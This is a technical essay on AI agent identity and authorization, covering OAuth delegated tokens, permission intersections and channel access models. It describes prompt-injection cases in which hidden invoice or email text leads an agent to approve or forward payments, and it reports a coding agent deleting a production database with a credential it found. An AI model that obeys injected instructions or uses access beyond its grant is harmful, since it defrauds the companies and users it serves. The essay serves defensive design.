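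An administrator or developer starts with a blueprint, which Microsoft describes as a template holding the credentials and policies for every agent identity made from it. Each identity has its own permissions in the systems it uses. For systems that accept only user accounts, Microsoft lets an agent have a second account, which is marked as belonging to an AI agent and paired with its main identity.

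A company could create identities for four invoice agents from one blueprint, then remove one agent's permissions without changing the others'. But according to Microsoft, agents use the blueprint's credentials to request their access tokens, so replacing stolen credentials would affect all four. Agents also inherit permissions granted to the blueprint, so an administrator who wanted to remove one of those permissions from a single agent would have to change the blueprint too.

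AWS recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent. An AWS role is an identity with a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. Having one role per type is close to the Coalition's per-function unit, because all four invoice agents could share one role. AWS also tells organisations to set a company-wide rule that stops agents from taking on roles meant for people. Its AgentCore service adds another kind of identity, which belongs to the agent and lets AWS issue tokens that also carry information about the user.

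On Google's platform, the agent itself is the principal, and administrators grant permissions directly to its identifier. The identifier contains the organisation's name in the system, the Google service and the full path to the resource that hosts the agent, so four separately hosted invoice agents would have four identities. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says the identity is tied to the agent's lifecycle and is more secure than a service account. By default, a Google policy binds the agent's credentials to a certificate that the agent must present when it connects, which addresses the weakness of bearer tokens.

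Google's arrangement is the simplest for the engineer at two in the morning. Microsoft's offers control over single agents and whole groups, and AWS's depends the most on how finely the company divides its agent types. These are differences in the default designs. A company using AWS could create a separate role for each office, and one using Google could run all four offices' invoices through one hosted agent.

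A separate identity doesn't guarantee that logs will clearly identify the agent, either. Microsoft acknowledges that the activity logs for Graph, the interface through which programs reach many of its services, list agents as applications and their paired accounts as users. Investigators have to compare these logs with the sign-in logs to learn which entries came from agents. In AWS, the tag that marks an agent appears mainly in records of administrative requests, so AWS advises investigators to search for the role's name first. That works only if whoever created the role followed the naming rule.

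### Permanent or temporary identities

The remaining question is how long an agent's identity should last. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or change with each task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

If the northern invoice agent keeps one identity for years, the company can build up a history of its behaviour, assign it an owner and block it by name. The account may outlive the job, though, without anyone noticing until an attacker uses it. If the agent gets a new identity every night, an old one is of little use to an attacker. But blocking one night's identity won't stop the next night's run, and an investigator has to link hundreds of short-lived identities to see that the same agent has been making the same mistake since spring.

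The summary of a paper by the Coalition for Secure AI proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent, while a later section calls for one that lasts the agent's entire lifecycle. The two are compatible if the agent keeps a permanent name and receives temporary credentials under it. The company can then block the name, and a stolen credential soon stops working. NIST has since warned that many organisations run short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials should be short-lived too.

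Permanent accounts also have to be closed in every system where they exist. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, an existing standard for automatically creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, could manage agents' identities too. An administrator would then not have to close an agent's accounts separately in the payment system, the document store and the purchasing system.

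The paper's proposed project belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds worked examples of security practice. The NCCoE plans to assemble a system from commercial products in its laboratory and base a guide on it. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper and describes the demonstration project as still planned in the listing for a November 10 conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

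The NCCoE project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". The centre has published a summary of the responses and is taking further comments on a rolling basis, but has not yet produced a draft project description. The work will begin with agents inside organisations, where the employer controls both the agent and many of the systems it uses. The project may not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a customer's shopping assistant visiting an online store, until a later stage.

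## The case for a token that names both the user and the agent

When the invoice agent drafts a payment from its own account, the payment system can identify the agent but may not be able to identify who asked for the payment. If the agent uses Amira's access instead, the system can identify only Amira. A delegated token names both, so the
system can apply a limit based on Amira's role and, if necessary, refuse that agent without blocking Amira.

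Two industry papers argue for this approach. South recommends replacing impersonation with delegated authority, so that an agent can prove what its user has allowed it to do while remaining distinguishable from the user. The Coalition for Secure AI also prefers delegation for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations.

The Coalition also divides an agent's permissions into its own rights, which an administrator grants directly to the agent, and delegated rights, which the agent exercises for someone else using a token that names both the agent and that person. In the Coalition's worked example, an invoice agent reads invoices and purchase orders with its own credentials. When someone in accounts payable starts a session, the agent also receives a token that lets it view invoices and propose payments on that person's behalf, for certain cost centres only.

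Amira's agent needs the same split. She can't read purchase orders, so she can't delegate that permission, and the agent has to read them under its own rights. It can draft payments under hers. Supporters of delegated tokens accept that agents need their own identities, because a token can't name an agent that doesn't have one.

### How an agent gets a delegated token

The standard method is token exchange, an OAuth extension in which a program gives the authorization server one token and gets back another for a different use. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out the procedure. It would work like this on one of Amira's daytime runs.

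1. Amira signs in, and the agent receives a token that represents her. The agent also holds a token for its own identity.
2. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server, hers as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also states which service it wants to use and what scope it needs.
3. The authorization server checks that both tokens are valid and that company policy allows this agent to act for Amira. Her token may help to settle the second point, because it can include a field called `may_act` that names who is allowed to act for her.
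4. If the request passes, the authorization server returns a new token that names them both, with a scope and an expiry time.
5. The agent sends the new token with its requests to the payment system.

In the second step, the authorization server can also require the program to prove its identity as an OAuth client. Jones and colleagues leave this choice to each organisation, but warn that without the requirement, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

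The new token gives the agent less access than Amira has only if someone configures it that way. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but they leave the policy to whoever runs the authorization server. An agent can also accidentally request more access than it needs. If the invoice agent requests one token to read files in the document store and draft payments in the payment system, it is formally requesting both scopes at both services. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

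### Reading the token

The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format made up of named fields and usually a signature that reveals any tampering. It travels as a long encoded string. Decoded, the token for Amira's agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "amira",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-north" },
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:draft",
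  "exp": 1796652300
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the authorization server that issued the token. The other fields answer the questions that the payment system needs to ask.

- **Subject (`sub`)** is the person whose authority the agent is using.
- **Actor (`act`)** is the agent using it, in this case the northern office's copy.
- **Audience (`aud`)** is the service that the token is meant for. The payroll system should refuse it.
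- **Scope (`scope`)** lists what the token permits. Amira can approve payments, but this token doesn't let the agent do so.
- **Expiry (`exp`)** is the time when the token stops being valid, in seconds since the start of 1970. This one expires at 14:05 UTC on December 7, 2026.

If the authorization server issued the token at 14:00, it expires five minutes later, at 14:05. The Coalition recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for delegated tokens, while the examples in the standard range from one minute to an hour. The expiry time applies to the whole token, and the actor field can't set a separate deadline for the agent because it only identifies the agent.

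When a token names both the user and the agent, a service can set rules for the combination. The Coalition's sample rule allows a payment only if the actor is an invoice agent, the subject is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. The payment would fail if the same agent were acting for someone in marketing, or if a different agent were acting for Amira.

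Deleting the `act` line from the example turns it into an impersonation token. An agent gets one if it sends the authorization server only Amira's token, because Jones and colleagues require an actor token for delegation. Even when the agent sends both, the server may issue a token that doesn't name both. An impersonation token is still much safer than a pasted password, because it expires and its scope can exclude approvals. But it doesn't show the payment system that an agent is involved.

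An ordinary app grant falls between the two. Its tokens represent Amira's permission and may include a `client_id` field identifying the application she approved. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed addition to the standard, explains why this field often isn't enough. One registered application may run many agents, and a request may pass through several services before it arrives. The field shows which application registered with the authorization server, but it may not show which agent is acting.

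| Token | What it shows about the software | What the payment system could block without blocking Amira |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation token | Nothing | Nothing, because the agent looks like her |
| App grant token with a client identifier | The registered application | Every agent that the application runs for her |
| Delegated token | The individual agent | That agent |

The last row assumes that each regional copy of the agent has its own name.

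A delegated token may also be a bearer token. The log will then show the invoice agent acting for Amira even when a thief is using a stolen copy.

### Passing work to a second agent

Suppose the invoice agent asks another agent to check whether a supplier's bank details match its earlier invoices. The supplier checker needs to read invoices but not to draft payments. It takes the token that it received from the invoice agent, presents it to the authorization server along with its own, and gets back something like this:

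```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "amira",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-north" }
  },
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1796652180
}
```

Amira is still the subject. The outer actor is now the supplier checker, which is making the request, and the invoice agent is nested inside it as an earlier actor. The scope no longer includes `payments:draft`, and the token expires two minutes sooner than the first one. A third agent would add another layer, with the oldest actor always innermost.

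The authorization server has to be set up to narrow the scope this way. The Coalition says permissions should shrink at each step and must never exceed the delegator's. It also tells organisations to limit the length of the chains they control. McGuinness suggests that systems handling chains across organisations support at least four actors. A server that receives a longer chain than it allows would have to reject the request, because quietly dropping the oldest names would falsify the history.

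Jones and colleagues require a service making an access decision to consider only the token's outer fields and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors for information only. The payment system can log that the invoice agent passed the job to the supplier checker, but it must not grant or refuse access on that basis.

If an engineer tells the payment system to refuse `invoice-agent-north`, that rule does not cover the supplier checker's token, which lists the invoice agent only as an earlier actor. To stop the work the invoice agent handed to the supplier checker, the engineer also has to block the supplier checker or have the authorization server cancel the tokens further down the chain.

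The restriction makes sense because, as McGuinness points out, only the latest issuer's signature backs the inner names. If the chain has crossed three companies, the last company's authorization server is repeating what it received from the others. Nested actor fields don't meet South's higher standard, under which a service at the end of a chain should be able to verify every step back to the user cryptographically.

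Several proposals try to supply the missing proof. A draft on "actor receipts" from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, would add a signed record of which issuer added each actor. A related IETF draft would link proofs from successive actors, which recipients could check against the actors' own keys. A third defines six ways to disclose the chain of actors, three of which require each actor to sign its step. Some of the six reveal only part of the chain, which may matter to a company that doesn't want outsiders to learn which agents it uses.

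As an alternative, South describes token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, that let whoever holds a token make a more restricted copy without contacting the authorization server. The invoice agent could hand the supplier checker a read-only copy immediately, whereas token exchange adds a delay at every step. But the copies are hard to cancel because the authorization server never sees them. For a company that mainly wants to be able to stop an agent, token exchange's delay is probably worth accepting.

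### The standards still in progress

Token exchange is a published standard, but most of the work on applying it to agents is still in Internet-Drafts, which expire within six months unless renewed. Anyone can submit a draft, so its existence is weak evidence that the industry will adopt it.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) has the most institutional support of the drafts here, and the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted it. It deals with access between companies. Suppose the application that runs Amira's agent needs contracts from another firm's document service, and she signs in to both through her employer's identity provider. In an ordinary OAuth connection, she would approve the link on the document service's consent page, and the link would not be visible to her employer's identity provider.

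Under the draft, the application instead sends proof of Amira's sign-in to the identity provider and requests access to the document service. If her employer's policy allows it, the identity provider returns a signed grant addressed to the document service's authorization server. If the request also meets that server's own rules, the server issues an access token. Amira doesn't have to approve anything at the document service, and her employer can control which applications connect to it.

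One of Parecki and colleagues' examples is an AI agent using outside tools, but their draft doesn't yet produce the token South wants. The grant must contain Amira's identifier and the application's client identifier. The application may also send an actor token, but the draft doesn't define what the identity provider should do with it, and it leaves the actor field to future extensions. The draft warns that a program could exaggerate what the actor is allowed to do by pairing a genuine user token with an unrelated actor token. It also warns against substituting the client's identity for the actor's.

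The draft recommends this method only for programs that can keep a secret. Other programs, including many agents on laptops, should still send the user to a consent page. Version 04 of the draft, from May 2026, was due to expire on November 22.

McGuinness, who co-wrote that draft, wrote the actor profile to fill the gap it leaves. The profile would require each actor entry to state who assigned the agent's name, because two companies may each have an "invoice-agent". It also recommends a label that distinguishes AI agents from users and conventional services. Organisations would still decide, separately or by agreement, whether a particular agent may act for a particular person. McGuinness submitted the profile as an individual in April 2026, and that version was due to expire on November 1.

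An earlier proposal, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, focused on the consent page. It would have let an application specify which agent it wanted the user to approve, and required the agent to authenticate itself before the authorization server issued a token. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) published the last version in August 2025, and it expired the following February. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), a July draft from Alibaba, continues the idea, combining several OAuth extensions to cover access across organisations, evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents.

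South reports that the original design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authentication. By October 2025 its developers had settled on OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth, with a required safeguard against stolen authorization codes. These requirements cover the connection between the agent's software and an MCP server, a program that gives the agent access to another system's functions, but not the server's own connection to that other system.

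An agent's name can be lost at the second connection, between the MCP server and the system it calls. Amira's agent might present a delegated token to an MCP server, which then calls the payment system with its own key. That key would identify the MCP server, but perhaps not Amira or the agent. South found that developers often built this connection in their own way.

South also criticised MCP's use of automatic registration, which let any program obtain a client identifier that wasn't linked to an accountable developer. One proposed remedy was for each program to publish a description of itself at a web address it controls. MCP has since had a new version, dated July 28, 2026, so South's account may no longer describe all of its rules.

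### Who answers for work nobody is watching?

Clinton objects to an agent carrying someone's delegated identity into systems that the person isn't watching, which is the situation delegated tokens seem designed for. Clinton argues that this makes it unclear who is accountable, which leads to incidents that nobody can explain.

If the agent had used a delegated token for the disputed payment to a fraudulent supplier, the log would show that it drafted the payment using Amira's authority. The log would not show whether Amira asked for that payment, whether the agent misunderstood her or whether it followed instructions hidden in an invoice. People could also still disagree about who should answer for the result. Amira might blame the administrator who allowed the agent to act for her, and the administrator might reply that Amira started the agent.

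Supporters of delegation can fairly answer that removing a name from the token doesn't make it clearer who is responsible. A token with both names at least lets investigators start with either the user or the agent. The company can settle responsibility in advance by giving each agent a named owner, as Microsoft does with sponsors.

A token that names both the user and the agent can also keep better evidence of the user's instruction. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which turns a user's request into a signed record called an Intent Mandate. The user's approval of a particular purchase creates a second signed record, the Cart Mandate. Together, the records show what the user asked for and whose authority the agent had. But for tasks authorised in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the user's conditions, so a person may not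 have looked at the purchase before it went through.

Anthropic's products also fall between the two ends of Clinton's spectrum more often than Clinton allows. Claude Cowork, which Clinton puts at the human end, increasingly runs in the cloud rather than on its users' machines. When a user starts a long task and goes to lunch, Cowork is already close to the middle.

The disagreement is sharpest over work that lasts for days. For the agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee, South recommends a durable delegated identity, separate from the manager's, and a way for the agent to ask a person about unusual decisions. Clinton would presumably prefer a single-purpose service account. Token exchange can support South's choice, because Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token when the agent must keep working while the user is absent.

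Clinton's argument is stronger for Amira's nightly runs, where putting her name in the token would suggest more involvement than she has. The Coalition's split is a sensible solution. The agent could use delegated rights when she starts it during the day and its own narrow rights at night, with the finance team as its owner. The log would then name Amira only for work she had requested.

### One subject, several colleagues

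A delegated token has one subject, so when several colleagues direct an invoice agent in a shared channel, the authorization server has to choose which of them to name. Nested actors list only the agents that handled the work, so they don't record the other colleagues who asked for it.

For each request, the agent could get a new token that names the person who made the request. That would stop a trainee from using Amira's permissions to open a record, but it would not prevent the kind of leak South describes with the finance chief's agent. More detailed access rules can help but are complicated to build.

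For shared channels, the agent's own account is usually the better choice, as in Claude Tag. The organisation can still record who sent each message, but it can't rely on a single subject field to describe what the whole group is allowed to see.

### When the service ignores the actor

The actor field is useful only if services read it. Jones and colleagues define what the field means but do not require every service to base its decisions on it. An older payment system might check only the subject and scope, find that Amira may draft payments, and write only her name in its log. The result would be much the same as impersonation, even though the agent had a delegated token.

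McGuinness says that existing systems represent actors inconsistently and that many infer the agent from the client identifier. Services also have no standard way to indicate that they support the actor field, so companies have to arrange its use with each one separately. Before relying on delegated tokens to cut off an agent alone, a company should therefore test whether the service can refuse that agent and still accept its user.

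South suggests putting a gateway in front of older services. The gateway reads the delegated token, checks its policy, and swaps the token for the simple key that the older service expects. It can log the names of both the user and the agent, and turn away a single agent. The company gets most of the benefit without replacing its payment system, and a gateway may be the only realistic option for twenty-year-old software.

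However, the gateway has to be the only way in. If the agent finds another key to the payment system, it can bypass the gateway and leave no record there. The older system's log will also show only the gateway's key, so investigators have to match two sets of records. The Coalition insists on checks at the service as well as at the gateway. This is sound advice, but the owner of a system that can't read the actor field would have to rebuild part of it to comply.

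Browser agents are harder still because, as South observes, an agent that clicks through web pages bypasses the controls built around tokens. One proposed remedy, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent's platform sign its web requests so that a site, such as a shop, can recognise the platform. The signature doesn't prove what the customer has allowed the agent to do.

### More agents, more consent requests

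If users have to approve each agent, service and new permission, they soon face a lot of requests. South imagines one person with dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day. If people approved requests by reflex, the record of their consent would prove very little.

Token exchange doesn't itself require a consent page. After the initial sign-in, the authorization server can check each exchange against policy, so Amira doesn't have to approve every five-minute token. An administrator might allow the invoice agent to draft payments for any accounts-payable analyst, up to a fixed amount and only to existing suppliers. South recommends setting such limits in advance and having software enforce them.

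The user could also approve a goal in ordinary language, such as booking travel for a conference, which the system translates into specific permissions. This is easier for the user, but the translation can introduce mistakes. If Amira asks the agent to "deal with the overdue invoices", the system has to decide whether that includes paying them. South would use AI to help write the rules and conventional software to enforce them, so that an agent that misreads the request still can't exceed the limits.

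The system can then ask the user only about unusual or risky actions. An OpenID standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication lets the agent send a request to the user's phone and continue other work while it waits. If the invoice agent came across a new supplier at two in the morning, it could leave that payment for Amira to consider at eight and continue with the rest.

These measures reduce the number of requests by moving decisions from the user to an administrator. The draft by Parecki and colleagues does the same by replacing the document service's consent page with the employer's policy. That is reasonable at work, where the data belongs to the employer and Amira may not know what a scope covers. It suits consumers less well because they have no administrator, and a company that decided for them might have its own reasons for wanting the agent to have access.

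## Whose permissions should limit the agent

Even if a token names both Amira and her agent, the payment system still needs a rule for what the agent may do. It could apply Amira's permissions, the agent's, or only those they share.

### The invoice agent's permissions as sets

Call Amira's permissions *U*, for user, and the permissions that the task requires *T*:

- *U* = {read invoices, draft payments, approve payments, read payroll}
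- *T* = {read invoices, draft payments, read purchase orders}

An administrator grants the agent its own set of permissions, *G*. Suppose the administrator chooses exactly the right set, so that *G* = *T*. The permissions the agent can actually use, *E*, then depend on the company's rule. The symbol ∩ means the permissions that appear in both sets.

| Rule | What the agent can do without needing to | What it needs to do but can't | What Amira can reach only through the agent |
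|---|---|---|---|
| User's access: *E* = *U* | Approve payments, read payroll | Read purchase orders | Nothing |
| Agent's own account: *E* = *G* | Nothing | Nothing | Purchase orders |
| Intersection: *E* = *U* ∩ *G* | Nothing | Read purchase orders | Nothing |

Amira's access gives the agent permissions it doesn't need, often in large blocks. *AC4A* (2026), a proposal for finer permissions, gives the example of a user who wants an agent to create one calendar event and has to give it the whole calendar interface. The agent could then read or change every other event.

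With its own account, the agent can do the whole job. But Amira can ask it what a purchase order contains, so the company can no longer guarantee that nobody gains access by using an agent.

The intersection keeps that guarantee, but the agent can't finish its job. It couldn't finish with Amira's full access either, because that doesn't include purchase orders. Compared with her access, the intersection removes only approvals and payroll, which the task doesn't need. The main drawback is that an administrator has to work out *G* and keep it up to date, and avoiding that work was much of the reason to use her access.

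Using the intersection gives a different result from using the agent's own account only when the agent has a permission that the user lacks. If Amira could read purchase orders, the two rules would give the same result.

### Getting the purchase orders back

The Coalition for Secure AI separates the rights an agent holds itself, *O*, from those it may use only on someone's behalf, *D*. If the user's rights are *U*, the agent's effective rights are *E* = *O* ∪ (*U* ∩ *D*), which means all the rights in *O* plus the rights in *D* that the user also has. For example, *O* might contain only reading purchase orders, while *D* contains reading invoices and drafting payments. The agent can then do all three for a user who may read invoices and draft payments, even if that user can't read purchase orders.

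Amira can still learn about purchase orders through the agent, but the company now knows which permission allows this. The company could tell the agent to report only whether an invoice matches, but that instruction is weak protection because an agent that has read the order may repeat its contents.

An agent might avoid the problem by doing the task differently. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that an agent should consider permissions when it chooses its plan. Before asking for more permissions, it should look for an adequate plan π with *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, where *A*(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and *G* is the agent's current grant. In their example, an agent could prepare a report from approved records on the spot or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission the agent requests,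 but the agent can prepare the report without it.

The purchasing system could compare the invoices with the orders itself and return only "match" or "no match". The company could let Amira use that check without letting her read the orders, and the intersection would then cover the whole task. The company would have to restrict the check, though, because if it accepted any amount she typed, she could find the agreed price by trying several.

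The intersection also has no obvious meaning when the agent runs overnight without a request from any user. The agent can use its own rights then, but someone has to decide who may read the results. If it leaves Amira a note that quotes a purchase order, she can read the quoted text even if she doesn't have permission to open the order.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with more authority than its caller that someone tricks into misusing that authority. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy. It adds that manipulating a model can cause wrong actions, rather than only wrong text, once the model has access to tools.

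*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when the user lacks permission for the target of a request and the agent uses its own permission to carry it out. In its example, an employee asks to see everyone's salary. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can because it does administrative work there. By this definition, Amira's question about a purchase order makes her agent a confused deputy even if she asks innocently. The intersection rules out every such case because *E* never includes anything outside *U*.

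Prompt injection creates a case that the definition misses. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the uncertainty in the traditional problem is about whom the program is serving. With an agent, the uncertainty is about what the user wanted, because the agent can't reliably tell the user's request from instructions in the material it reads. Suppose hidden text in an invoice tells Amira's agent to approve a payment. If the agent has her access, it can comply without anyone exceeding their permissions, because she is allowed to approve payments.

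*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the user authorised only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain can identify its caller, but it can't detect that an email prompted the call.

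The intersection would limit the damage to Amira's company, because an agent that can't approve payments can only draft them. But the agent could still draft a fraudulent payment for an attacker, and that draft would wait for a person's approval alongside genuine ones.

More precise permissions would help with that. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send a summary to one named person. If the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail service will accept a message to anyone, even though it checks the credential correctly. The scope `payments:draft` has the same weakness because it doesn't name suppliers. The Coalition's sample rule, with its approved suppliers and maximum amount, would catch a draft to an unknown account without relying on a person to notice it.

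### Okta's salary test

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a test, published in June, of whether an agent could get more access than its user. Okta sells identity software, including the product that did well in the test.

The test used a finance server with three scopes: reading one's own salary, reading every salary, and changing anyone's pay. Charlie, an engineer, was allowed to read only his own salary. Alice, who plans compensation, could read every salary, and Bob, the finance chief, could also change them. For each person, an assistant agent requested the first scope alone, then the first two, then all three.

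Okta ran the requests under two arrangements. In one, it registered the agent as a service application (an ordinary software client) that used token exchange to act for the user. In the other, the agent had its own identity and used Cross-App Access, Okta's name for a method based on the identity assertion draft by Parecki and colleagues.

| User | Requests within the user's entitlement | Granted to the service application | Granted to the agent with its own identity |
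|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Alice | 2 of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bob | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 |

The service application received everything it requested, including a token that would let Charlie's agent read the chief executive's salary and change anyone's pay. When the agent had its own identity, it received only the access each user was entitled to.

Okta concludes that a service application is the wrong identity for an agent, but I think the test supports a narrower conclusion. The token exchange standard leaves the policy to whoever runs the authorization server, and Okta says its service-application route checks the application's grants and ignores the user's. The decoded tokens show that both routes end at the same authorization server, which did check Charlie's entitlement on one of them. A company could presumably require that check for token exchange too, if its server supports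 it.

The service application's token even listed Charlie as its subject. So naming the user in a token doesn't limit the agent unless a server also checks the requested scope against that user's permissions.

The successful route didn't calculate an intersection either. When Charlie's agent asked for his salary and everyone else's in one request, the server refused the whole request instead of granting the part he was entitled to. If Amira's agent asked such a server for invoices, drafts and purchase orders at once, it would get nothing and have to ask again for less.

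Okta also mentions an incident at PocketOS, where a coding agent found a long-lived credential with excessive permissions and used it to delete a production database in seconds. Okta acknowledges that this happened by a different route, and an intersection check when a server issues tokens wouldn't have stopped it, because the agent already had a working credential.

### Should a Slack channel decide what its members can reach?

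Anthropic chose not to use the intersection in Claude Tag's shared channels, where Claude works from its own accounts. Anthropic says that a member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings give Claude access. It calls this unusual but necessary for agents that work autonomously with a team. If *G*ₖ is the access that administrators give channel *k*, then *E* = *G*ₖ for everyone in that channel.

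This makes the agent predictable, and colleagues don't get different answers to the same question. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) points out that it also stops people from bringing their own privileges into the channel, so Claude can write only in places an administrator chose.

Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* agrees that Claude should have its own identity but objects that the connected systems never receive the agent's and the requester's identities together, so they can't apply a rule about who asked. Curity, which sells a competing product, also objects that access isn't decided afresh for each request and that Claude's accounts stay valid between tasks.

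Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, calls the problem "authorization laundering" and identifies it as a confused deputy. For example, a product manager could have Claude reverse a software deployment without having permission to do so. Borah, who works for the security vendor Akto, adds that people join Slack channels for visibility or convenience, and whoever invites them may not realise that the invitation also lets them use Claude's access.

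The access can be wider than an administrator intended. Tenable found that, for services such as Google Drive, Claude uses the credential of the administrator who connected the service. Members of the channel might then reach that administrator's files through Claude. Anthropic advises companies to connect a dedicated account instead. It also warns that the first credential an administrator adds for a service on the main connectors page applies throughout Slack as soon as they save it. An administrator who connects the purchasing system there for the finance team could open it to every channel.

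Anthropic's first answer to the repository problem is to limit each channel's access to what its least-privileged member may see. For a channel with *n* members, that means *G*ₖ ⊆ *U*₁ ∩ *U*₂ ∩ … ∩ *U*ₙ. Nobody could then gain extra access through Claude. But if Amira is in the channel, Claude can't read purchase orders there, even for colleagues who may read them. An administrator also has to reconsider the settings whenever someone joins or changes jobs. Anyone in the workspace can usually join a public channel, so its access has to be limited to what all of them may see.

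Companies can also limit who may invoke Claude. On the Enterprise plan, an owner can restrict it to people with certain roles, but Anthropic says the restriction applies to the whole workspace, and an owner can't list who may use Claude in a particular channel. So Amira's company couldn't let her use Claude in the accounts-payable channel but not in the purchasing channel, unless it kept her out of the purchasing channel altogether. People who can't invoke Claude can still read its replies in their channels.

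The most direct answer is a check that Anthropic announced in June 2026. Claude would act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it, so its permissions would be the intersection *G*ₖ ∩ *U*. In July, Tenable described the check as an optional addition to the channel model.

The check doesn't appear to have shipped. Borah listed it as missing in August. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) contain no entry for it up to November 12, although one from November 5 mentions unspecified "additional access controls" for Enterprise customers. In early December, Anthropic's documentation still said that "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked".

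Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* describes a different feature, which was available to a limited number of organisations in September. If Amira asks in a channel for something that only her own connectors can reach, Claude can ask for her consent and do that part of the work with her permissions. Her colleagues' requests still use the channel's access. The feature lets a task use Amira's access in addition to the channel's, whereas the planned check would remove whatever she isn't allowed to do.

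### When several people direct the agent

Mattermost, a workplace messaging platform, ties an agent's tools to the person who started the conversation. Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling* says that when a tool server uses OAuth, the agent cannot run the tool under its own account. Only the person who started the conversation can approve a tool call, and the server rejects approval from anyone else, including an administrator. This prevents a trainee from approving a call that uses Amira's access. But if a colleague from purchasing joined a conversation Amira started, they couldn't approve a search of the purchase orders under their own access. Tools that use a shared key still have that key's permissions.

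The intersection accounts for who asked but not for who will read the answer, so it wouldn't stop the finance chief's agent from posting salaries in a shared channel. A reply is safe only if every reader may see everything in it. Borah suggests checking the audience before posting. With Anthropic's personal connectors, the user can choose to review every result first, and Enterprise owners can require this review.

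Colleagues can also give an agent conflicting instructions while staying within their permissions. Amira might ask for a payment to a supplier today while her manager asks the agent to hold all payments to that supplier. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats each user as having separate authority, private information and goals. It proposes two fixed limits: when requests conflict, the agent follows the person with more authority, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises. The agent would therefore hold Amira's payment, which it couldn't decide from permissions alone.

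*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that goes further, keeping separate context, memory and tool results for each user so that nothing in one user's session can affect another's. This would stop a hidden instruction in a document that one colleague had opened from affecting the others' sessions. But it would also remove much of the reason to bring an agent into a shared channel, where the team wants it to follow the whole discussion.

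### What evidence would settle the question

When a known person makes the request, the safer default is to limit the agent to the permissions that it and that person share, plus a short list of the agent's own rights for anything else the task needs. This default would be harder to justify if legitimate tasks often needed permissions that the requester lacked. Okta's test can't show how often that happens, because it included no cases like the purchase orders, and the server should have refused every request that went beyond the user's entitlement.

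Without blocking anyone's work, a company could record, each time an agent used its own account, whether the person asking could have done the same thing directly. Reviewers would then sort the actions that person couldn't have taken into necessary steps, such as comparing an invoice with its purchase order, and access the person shouldn't have had. Anthropic could do the same with Claude Tag by running its planned check in the background before enforcing it.

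A fuller comparison would give the same agents and users the same tasks under each rule, with hidden instructions in some of the documents. It would count completed tasks, leaked records, fraudulent actions, the approvals users had to give and the hours administrators spent maintaining permissions. Zhou and Zhang would also have testers examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, even if the agent never causes them. For example, an agent with Amira's access might never open payroll during the trial, but open it a week after a model upgrade.

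## What each kind of revocation removes

An engineer who wants to stop the invoice agent may have several things to revoke. Revoking one interrupts the agent for a few seconds, while revoking another locks Amira out of everything.

The smallest revocation removes a single access token. If the agent holds a refresh token, it can get another access token almost at once, so the engineer needs to revoke the refresh token as well. Both tokens usually depend on an app grant. Removing the grant withdraws Amira's permission, and the application has to ask her again before it can act for her.

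The application also has a registration, the record that gives it a client identifier. Whoever runs the authorization server can disable the registration, which stops the application from getting new tokens for any user. If the agent has its own account, an administrator can disable that instead. This also stops the agent from getting new delegated tokens, because it can no longer authenticate to the authorization server.

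The remaining choices affect Amira directly. An administrator can end her login sessions, which forces her to sign in again, or disable her account.

### How a program revokes its own token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a standard way for a program to cancel a token it no longer needs, for example because the user has logged out or uninstalled the program. If Amira uninstalled the invoice agent, the agent could cancel its token this way.

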